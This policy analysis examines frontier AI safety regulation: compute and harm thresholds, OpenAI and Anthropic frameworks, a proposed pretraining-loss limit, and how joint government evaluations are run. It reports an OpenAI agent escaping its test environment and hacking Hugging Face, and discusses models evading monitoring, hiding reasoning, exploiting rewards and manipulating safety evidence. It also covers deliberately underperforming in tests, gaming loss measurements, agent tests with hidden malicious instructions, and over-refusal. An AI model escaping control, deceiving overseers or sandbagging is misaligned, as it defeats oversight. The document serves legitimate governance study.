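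*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the company's largest models may still have used more. Even so, a threshold of 10^26 operations no longer marks out the frontier, because it misses a leading developer's other models.

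Anthropic has recommended since June that lawmakers lower the training-compute threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). The company expects the change to affect it more than most rivals because it believes its training is more efficient. The change would bring American thresholds into line with the EU's. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

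### What counts as a catastrophe

California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same words. The definition covers a single incident in which a model foreseeably contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

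The EU defines systemic risks as those that come from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, but it sets no numerical threshold for that harm. A single death can trigger its separate duty to report serious incidents.

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is at least 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for economic damage.

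The table below applies the three definitions to four invented harms. It shows that the kind of conduct matters as much as the numbers.

| Harm | California and New York | EU Code | OpenAI's voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | Yes | Yes | No, too small |
| A criminal steers the model through the same attack, with the same damage | **No**, a human supervised it | Yes | No, too small |
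| A novice follows a model's expert advice and kills 30 people with a chemical weapon | No, too few people | Yes | No, too small |
| A model-run influence campaign changes an election result, with no injuries or property damage | No, manipulation is not on the list | Yes | No |

The second case is the most surprising, because human hackers using AI as a tool are among the most familiar threats. The two state laws exclude these hackers from their definition, however much damage the hackers do. A drafter who copied California's figures but not its list of conduct would produce a very different standard.

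These differences have already mattered. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That result is unsurprising, because most of the incidents reportable under the statute involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has actually happened. The only other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said instead that the law missed the incident because of its computing threshold, and both explanations could be true.

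The same incident may have been reportable under the EU AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report it but that similar incidents might not have to be reported in future. OpenAI did file a report, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it had to. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

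After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Definitions can differ even within one statute. SB 53's reporting rules count the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, while its whistleblower provisions also count theft that leads to loss of property.

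### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI now has separate documents for its legal duties and its voluntary policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework California requires and the public summary of the one the EU Code requires. Its Preparedness Framework remains in place and, according to OpenAI, covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic made the same split in December 2025, when it published the thinner compliance document that Gallagher criticised. The news site TensorFeed found no separate compliance document from Google DeepMind.

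OpenAI's legal document adopts the lower threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It refers to "fatalities", whereas the statutes also count serious injuries, but OpenAI gives the figure as an example, so it has not ruled injuries out. The document uses three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, instead of the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's voluntary policy. But the second CBRN tier depends on the same "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices as the voluntary policy, and neither document defines that phrase.

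OpenAI's framework also leaves the company several ways to opt out. OpenAI sets levels of test performance in advance, but uses them only as a first screen before making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It says that it "may" use independent evaluators. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it considers better suited to monitoring after release. To prove that OpenAI had broken this framework, a prosecutor in California would have to show that it had failed to exercise a judgement, which is much harder than showing that it had ignored a test result.

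Writing a framework for several jurisdictions appears to take little work. OpenAI covered California and the EU in about twenty pages, and much of the content came from work it was already doing. The document is weaker evidence about the total burden of regulation, because for EU purposes it is only a public summary. The full framework, the model reports and the tests must take far more work.

The split also suggests that developers worry about being legally bound by what they write. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so every ambitious promise in that document adds legal risk, which a developer can avoid by putting the promise in a different document. OpenAI gives a more innocent reason, that its voluntary policy uses different definitions and has to evolve with the science. Both reasons may have played a part. A law that enforces whatever developers choose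 to promise gives them a reason to promise less, and a common standard would limit this by setting a minimum.

### Conflicts, duplication and differences in wording

Obeying the EU, California or New York rules on testing for catastrophic risk does not appear to require breaking any of the others. A conflict would most likely come from secrecy laws. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, so American law could forbid a developer to share a result that a foreign regulator wanted to see. California avoids a conflict with federal law by letting developers redact whatever that law requires them to, and a common standard would need a similar rule.

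Duplication is much more common. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. A developer will still have to send its summaries of internal risk to two state offices and report the same incident to both on different deadlines. Both laws partly address this by letting each state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents in place of its own. Mutual recognition of results across national borders raises harder questions.

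Some differences seem to be only in the wording. California requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" ten matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer could probably send both states the same text today, but New York's regulator can make rules and could rely on the words "in detail" to ask for more.

The gaps that matter most to a drafter are in how much each text demands. Compared with California, the EU covers models trained with a tenth of the computing power, includes manipulation and human-directed attacks, and normally expects independent evaluators. The two texts differ in substance but don't conflict, since a developer can meet both by doing what the EU asks.

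### What fragmentation costs

Companies argue that every extra set of rules adds more work than is apparent from reading it. Each regulator has its own forms, deadlines and follow-up questions, and may read the same phrase differently. A developer has to track them all, and the few specialists who could be running tests often have to answer the questions instead. President Trump made a version of this argument in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, warning that a patchwork of 50 regimes would burden start-ups most. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

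The point about start-ups is weak here because the main duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue. The rest of the argument is more serious, but a developer can usually comply with every jurisdiction's rules by meeting the strictest one. If New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, a company that reports to both within 72 hours complies with both.

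How well the reply works depends on whether regulators accept the same test results. Suppose, for illustration, that a full set of evaluations costs $10 million and that adapting the results for one regulator costs $200,000. With five regulators, a developer that can reuse its results pays $11 million. If each regulator insists on its own evaluations, the developer pays $51 million. On these figures, repeated testing adds $40 million, a much greater burden than the $1 million spent on adapting results to five report formats.

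Fragmentation among the written laws has mostly placed a light burden on developers so far, because New York copied California's law and Illinois modelled its law on both. Government testing is more likely to create a heavier burden, since American and British teams each want access to the same unreleased model, perhaps in the same few weeks. Some repetition is still useful, because a second team can catch what the first one missed.

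Meeting the strictest rule also fails when rules conflict. China's tests penalise political content that other countries protect, so a developer offering a chatbot in both China and those countries would need two versions. This matters little for tests for weapons or hacking, because no government is asking for a more dangerous model.

A drafter who hears that fragmentation is too costly should therefore ask which rule forces the developer to repeat a test or build a different model. If one jurisdiction simply demands more, the complaint is about strictness, and harmonisation would help only if that jurisdiction relaxed its rules. New York's legislature, for example, originally passed a ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the state dropped the ban in the version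 that matches California's law.

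## Choosing the risks and thresholds a shared standard must cover

Governor Hochul complained that New York's original bill imposed duties without enough detail. A common standard could supply that detail, but its drafters would first have to choose which risks developers must test for, what the tests should measure, and which results should trigger action.

### Which risks to include

The table compares six approaches. "No" means that a text doesn't single out the risk, not that its authors consider it unimportant. The last row covers a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list that framework's main areas in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

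| Text | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Mass manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary policy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's two frameworks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| California and New York laws | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | No |
| Paris Call | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
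| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |

All six name biological weapons and loss of control, but they agree more closely about biology. Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same danger, a model that gives people with little training real help with a weapon. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specifies people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, and covers chemical weapons too. It has a separate threshold for novel weapons, which a model crosses if it can replace the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from.

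"Loss of control" covers several things. California's definition concerns a model that evades its developer or user, while Anthropic's threshold concerns a model that could carry out sabotage. Anthropic's threshold also depends partly on how much the company relies on the model and what the model can access. Of two companies with equally capable models, only the one that lets its model help train its successor might cross that threshold. A standard for loss of control must therefore record a model's permissions as well as its test scores.

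Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but there is a good case for including one in a shared standard. Testers can let a model attack a simulated company network, which is much closer to the real act than any permissible biology test. Bengio and colleagues also report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. It is harder to decide what should follow from a high score, because defenders need the same skills to find and fix weaknesses. A standard might therefore require developers to check who gets access instead of making every model refuse.

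Automated AI research appears only in the companies' own documents, including Google DeepMind's. Anthropic includes it because faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Anthropic's duties to delay also depend on this threshold, so a common standard that omitted automated research would do little to clarify those duties. But the threshold is hard to test because it describes the pace of a whole company's work. METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, which would trigger weaker safeguards.

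A first edition of the standard could set binding thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where testers can define a task and compare results. For loss of control and automated research, it could start by requiring developers to report the same facts in the same form. Developers would then have the weakest obligations on what may be the fastest-moving risk, so the drafter should also set a date to reconsider them.

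### Capability, remaining risk and added risk

Testers measure capability with the safeguards off. It is the easiest of the three quantities to compare between companies because it doesn't depend on how each one deploys its model. But under a threshold based on capability alone, developers get no credit for good safeguards, since equally capable models count as equally dangerous with or without them.

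Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. This is closer to what the public cares about, and Anthropic promises to analyse it for each threat in its regular risk reports. But an estimate of residual risk relies on tests of safeguards, and testers' failure to break a filter is weak evidence that nobody can. The estimate also goes out of date whenever the company changes a filter or gives more customers access.

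Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with the tools now available and a 10% chance with a new model, so the model adds 8 percentage points. If another company then releases a model that gives the attacker a 9% chance, the first model adds only 1 point, even though it hasn't changed.

A limit on marginal risk can also let the total risk keep growing. For example, a standard might allow any release that adds no more than 2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success with models already on the market. Five releases that each add 2 points would all be acceptable, and together they would raise that chance from 2% to 12%. A standard that measured every release against the original 2% would stop the second one, because it would bring the total increase to 4 points.

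Dated baselines prevent this. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives as an example baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But these dates will eventually become a problem. If governments improve vaccines and screen orders for dangerous DNA, a comparison with 2021 could overstate the danger. A standard should therefore let an independent body move the date for published reasons, but not because a rival has released a model.

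There is a reasonable argument for considering marginal risk. Withholding a model that adds nothing to what criminals can already get deprives the public of its benefits and protects nobody. Anthropic's policy allows the company to rely on this argument, but requires it to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant. If the industry's overall risk is high, the company must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A common standard could similarly let developers report marginal risk in their defence, but not use it to determine whether they have crossed a threshold.

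#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall downloaded weights. An open-weight release therefore permanently raises the baseline for marginal risk, which makes every later model from any company look less dangerous by comparison.

Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards by training it further, and ordinary training for harmless purposes can weaken them by accident. Most of the safeguards that could lower a closed model's residual risk, such as monitoring customers or banning accounts, don't exist once the weights are public. The residual risk from a capable attacker using an open-weight model is therefore close to the risk with no safeguards at all.

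Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight models need more cautious triggers before release. They work at Concordia AI and Z.AI, which develops large models, so at least one developer has endorsed this principle. Their framework uses red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. The safety margin depends on where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could cope.

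The framework also gives reasons not to be too strict with open-weight models. Outsiders can study them more thoroughly, and defenders can run them on their own computers. The largest ones need so much computing power and expertise that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. A standard could reflect this by using the same capability test for every model but counting only the safeguards that would survive the developer's chosen form of release.

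### When models pass the quick biology tests

Question sets can rule out biological risk only while models fail them. A model that passes may merely know the answers, or it may be able to give a novice enough practical help to make a weapon. Once every frontier model passes, the results no longer show whether the risk is low or high.

Harder questions would help for a while, but they would still test knowledge. A novice may fail because of contaminated cells or poor technique, which no written answer can fix. A trial in which novices carry out the steps themselves, which the Frontier Model Forum also describes, is more direct, but the results of Hong and colleagues' trial were still consistent with a wide range of possible effects.

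A standard therefore needs a rule for uncertain results, and the best rule depends on the cost of the safeguard. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without protection would cause an expected loss of $1 billion, and either of two measures would prevent it. A filter that costs $10 million is worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. A pause that costs $500 million is worth it only if the chance is above 50%. If the tests can only narrow the chance to between 20% and 60%, the developer should clearly apply the filter, but it remains uncertain whether a pause is worth it.

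The invented figures fit what companies have done. Several added filters in 2025 because they couldn't rule out the danger, while Anthropic cited the same kind of doubt when it dropped its promise to pause. A drafter can set two thresholds instead of one. A result below the lower threshold clears the model, and a result above the upper one requires the full safeguards. If the result falls between them, the developer applies the cheaper safeguards and must complete a harder test by a fixed date. The standard should also stop using a question set to clear models once most frontier models pass it.

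### Numbers, descriptions and safety arguments

Numeric thresholds are the easiest for outsiders to check, but they can quickly stop being useful. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A threshold of 85% would not have distinguished GPT-4 from any better model, and no model could have legitimately reached a threshold of 95%. Numeric thresholds can also measure the wrong thing, since high exam scores are weak evidence of whether a model will sabotage its developer.

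Written descriptions stay closer to the harm that people fear, and they don't need rewriting each time models improve. But readers disagree about what words like "significantly" and "meaningful" mean, and adding a number doesn't always settle the disagreement. For example, one of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for progress to reach double the normal rate, but someone still has to estimate what the rate would have been without AI.

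The third approach is to require a safety argument, in which the developer has to show that the risk is acceptably low. Anthropic structures its recommendations for the whole industry this way. The argument can combine test results, safeguards and facts about deployment. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, it should fail the requirement if the evidence is inconclusive, whereas under a rule that requires action only on proof of danger, it could carry on.

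A required argument works only if someone competent can reject it. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which ones are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers don't gravitate to the country with the most lenient ones. As models do more of the research behind these arguments, the risk will grow that a deceptive model could manipulate the evidence for its own safety, so Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence at that stage.

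These approaches work better together. For biological weapons, a standard could describe the danger in words, use a score on a named test to decide when a developer must submit a safety argument, and have an independent reviewer judge that argument. If all frontier models came to exceed that score, every frontier developer would have to submit an argument. That would create extra work, but it would be much safer than a test that clears every developer.

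### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic debated a numeric threshold for general capability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss "and other measurements", and would not cross one until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

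#### What loss measures

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text at the end of this stage. Most developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

To calculate a model's loss, a tester gives it text that it hasn't seen before. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss at that point is −ln(p), and the overall loss is the average over the text. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the loss as an equivalent number of equally likely tokens,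 which is 4 for the first model and 2 for the second.

Loss is useful as a basis for a limit because it summarises broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than exam questions, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power misses.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) analysed OpenAI's published losses for 13 models tested on its own computer code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Its best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. Going from there to 0.70 would take about two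 and a half months at the recent rate, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit above that level.

#### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the largest being that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of his post. The capability scores use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

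| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

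The table also shows why the two companies' losses should not be compared directly. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Claude's figures are much lower because each company uses its own data and units. Even on identical text, models may divide the words into different tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0.

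A common standard could fix most of this. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all frontier companies. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference in the example.

#### Making a model look worse

Companies usually want their models to score well, but a company near a limit on loss would want a worse score. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter "Z" could still be highly capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give any text containing that letter a probability of zero.

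An auditor would notice that trick, but others are harder to detect. A company could change the last phase of pretraining or train the model to predict something other than the next token. Either change could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product, and the company might have a legitimate technical reason for it. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to see whether its loss drops.

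According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a score for the finished model is harder to manipulate because customers care about what the product can do, not its pretraining loss. A company that wanted a lower capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. His argument is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, since they have no customers and the company could hold back effort in the test.

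#### Where a limit would push developers

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to use smaller models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to exploit flaws in its rewards. He reports that among four Claude models given the same later training, scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fall steadily with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

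But OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether hidden reasoning or badly designed rewards are more dangerous, and the published evidence doesn't show which.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while a limit stopped them from using the results. Capabilities could then jump if someone lifted or broke the limit. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because the limit would provide time and companies could add rules for later training. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

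#### Combining the measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside each company would check the results on unreleased models. Pachocki also mentioned other measurements, so the two mainly disagree about how much to rely on loss.

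Some of Kaplan's measures have the same weaknesses as loss. According to *Epoch AI*, notes on an Anthropic model document, the company's internal capability scores are not directly comparable with the public index because too little data links the two. A common limit would therefore require developers to use the same index. For AI research, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the work AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are easier to report than a rate of acceleration, but AI could do most of the work without doubling the pace of progress.

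A drafter who combines measures also has to decide whether a model must cross every limit or at least one. With a loss limit of 0.88 and a capability limit of 140, three of the four OpenAI models in the table cross one limit each. GPT-4.5 crosses the loss limit, and o1 and o3 cross the capability limit. A rule that requires crossing both limits would catch none of the four models, while a rule that requires crossing either would catch these three. The second rule also makes manipulation less rewarding, because a company that disguised a model's loss would still face the capability limit.

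Neither number shows whether a model can help with a virus or break into a network. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki acknowledges this gap as one of four challenges in his post. Developers could use a general limit to decide when to stop and run the biology, cyber and monitoring tests, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs.

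## Specifying how tests are run so that results can be compared

A threshold works as a common rule only if different testers get roughly the same result for the same model. In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore found this hard to achieve when they all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public question sets (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

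On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same examples. The teams then shared their code, read the model's answers together and found that the gap came from limits on the length of answers and from the code that picked out the final answer. The Singaporean team's corrected score was 96.2%.

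On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American team scored 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the UK team 73.3. This time the gap came from differences in method, not a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason before answering and spent longer refining its instructions. If SQuAD2.0 had measured a dangerous ability and the threshold had been 80, only the American result would have crossed it.

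Sharing code was enough to resolve the difference between the teams' maths scores. It explained why their reading scores differed but could not resolve the difference, because the teams had never agreed how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance.

### What the score measures

Before running a test, an evaluator has to define the ability it should measure, which researchers call the construct. "Hacking ability" is too vague. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Network's third joint exercise, in which one model solved 67.5% of the hacking puzzles in InterCode but only 10.5% of those in Cybench. The choice of puzzle set affected scores more than anything else the institutes varied. A developer that had promised to act when its model could solve half of "a standard set of hacking tasks" could have avoided acting by choosing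 Cybench.

What a test measures also depends on its rule for passing. Another part of the exercise tested whether AI agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks, would commit fraud or leak private information. Some tasks were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it ignored the instruction, but failed if it refused the whole task. On some other tasks, it also failed if it couldn't work the tools. The pass rate in English was about 40%, but the other 60% isn't the rate of harmful behaviour, because the failures include excessive caution and incompetence. A standard for dangerous behaviour would have to count those failures separately from harmful actions.

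A further difficulty for international standards is that the same request can be harmful in one country and harmless in another. In the second joint exercise, some prompts tested whether models would help to infringe copyright. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that Canadian reviewers found some of these prompts invalid under Canadian law. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. This should be less of a problem for tests of whether models help with weapons.

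### Model versions, prompts and tools

A model's name doesn't fully identify what an evaluator tested. According to *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, companies that host the same model can offer it with materially different capabilities. For example, a host may store the weights less precisely to save money, or limit how much text the model can read at once. The Network therefore wants evaluators to record the exact version, the host and the settings, and to state whether safeguards were on. It also suggests trying a few tasks first and investigating any large gap between the results and the developer's published scores.

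One setting, temperature, controls how random a model's answers are. In the third exercise, raising the temperature lowered one model's success rate on the hacking puzzles and hardly affected the other's. A standard that fixed a high temperature for everyone would have changed the gap between the two models' scores for reasons unrelated to their ability. Even at a temperature of zero, results aren't perfectly repeatable, because the way hosts process requests in batches adds some randomness.

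Prompts are harder to standardise. If every laboratory uses the same prompt, differences in scores reflect the models, but the prompt may suit some models better than others. A laboratory that searches for the best prompt learns more about what a determined attacker could achieve, but its score also depends on its own skill and patience. The Network recommends always grading answers the same way, and deciding how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test.

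Baseline scores and best-effort scores are both useful for a safety threshold. A standard could require each laboratory to run a common baseline setup, then report the best result it can get after at least a stated amount of effort. If two laboratories get the same baseline score but different best scores, the reader knows that the difference comes from elicitation.

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. To prevent this, the Network recommends splitting the tasks into three groups: a handful for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the last group until they have finished tuning.

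Changing a test setting doesn't always change the results. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools. The agents usually found a way around a missing tool, for example by running Python through the command line when they lacked the dedicated Python tool. But without that tool, one model used 13 times as many tokens on InterCode and the other used 120 times as many, so removing it might have made them fail under a tight computing budget.

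### Attempts and computing budget

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 10%. A second laboratory allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the second laboratory will report about 65%. If the threshold is 50%, the first laboratory will find the model below it and the second will find the model above it, although both tested the same model on the same tasks and neither made a mistake.

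Converting one of these scores into the other requires knowing how the successes are spread across tasks. If a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, it will score 10% however many attempts it gets. Real models are less consistent. In the third exercise, each of the two models had ten attempts at each of the 79 InterCode tasks. One model solved 45 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other did so on 39.

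Recording every attempt solves the conversion problem. Suppose a model solved a task on three of its ten attempts. If we pick two of the ten at random, the chance that both failed is 7/10 × 6/9, or about 47%, so the task counts as 0.53 towards a two-attempt score. Anyone with the full record can repeat this calculation for any number of attempts up to ten and average the results across tasks.

The standard still has to specify how many attempts count towards the threshold, and the best number depends on the threat. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked and can keep trying, so a score that allows many attempts is realistic. A novice who gets ten different protocols for growing a virus may be unable to tell which one is right, and each trial could take weeks, so a one-attempt score is closer to that situation.

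The computing budget needs a rule as well. The institutes normally limited agents to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. One model hit this limit on 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes because the model was using its tokens unproductively. The other model usually stopped long before the limit.

If a standard used this finding to set a permanent limit of 2.5 million tokens, it could badly underestimate what later models can do. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that the result may not hold for more capable models or other tasks, and the Network's guide cites UK AISI research in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks. UK AISI recommends finding the point at which more tokens stop helping a comparable model, and setting the limit above it. A standard could require this procedure without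 specifying a number of tokens.

Bugs in a test can lower a model's score even when its budget is generous. The agents ran into bugs in their simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Suppose a model fails 60 out of 100 tasks and runs into bugs in 40% of those failures. Its score is 40%, but 24 of the failures may be due to bugs, so it could have scored as high as 64% on a working test. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, because the model could have solved the affected tasks in other ways. The possible error is still a good reason to require evaluators to read a sample of failed attempts before they report that a model lacks an ability.

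### Graders

A computer can easily check whether an agent has found the hidden password in a hacking puzzle, but checking whether an answer about a crime would help a criminal is much harder. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another AI model to judge these answers.

The second joint exercise compared an AI judge with human reviewers. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The AI judge's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages, including Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

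Most often, the judge had approved an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, someone with a lock of a named man's hair asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the details would help the person go ahead.

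Errors of this size can matter more than the difference between two models. Human reviewers judged one tested model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%, a gap of about 11 points. If a laboratory used an AI judge for one model and human reviewers for the other, the difference in graders could hide a gap that size when the tests are in Japanese.

AI judges did worse with agents, which take many steps instead of giving one answer. In the third exercise, which used about 1,500 tasks, one judge disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% of the time and another about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people. A standard that allows AI judges should therefore require a check against human reviewers for each language and type of task, and set a minimum rate of agreement. The human reviewers also need clear instructions, because Vij and colleagues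 found that some of them changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

### Sample size and uncertainty

A model that solves 40% of 50 tasks might do better or worse on another 50 tasks of the same kind. For a proportion p and n tasks, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here, that is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or about 14 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true rate from 26% to 54%. If the threshold is 50%, the test hasn't shown whether the model is above or below it. With 200 tasks, the margin would be about 7 points, and a score of 40% would be clearly below the threshold.

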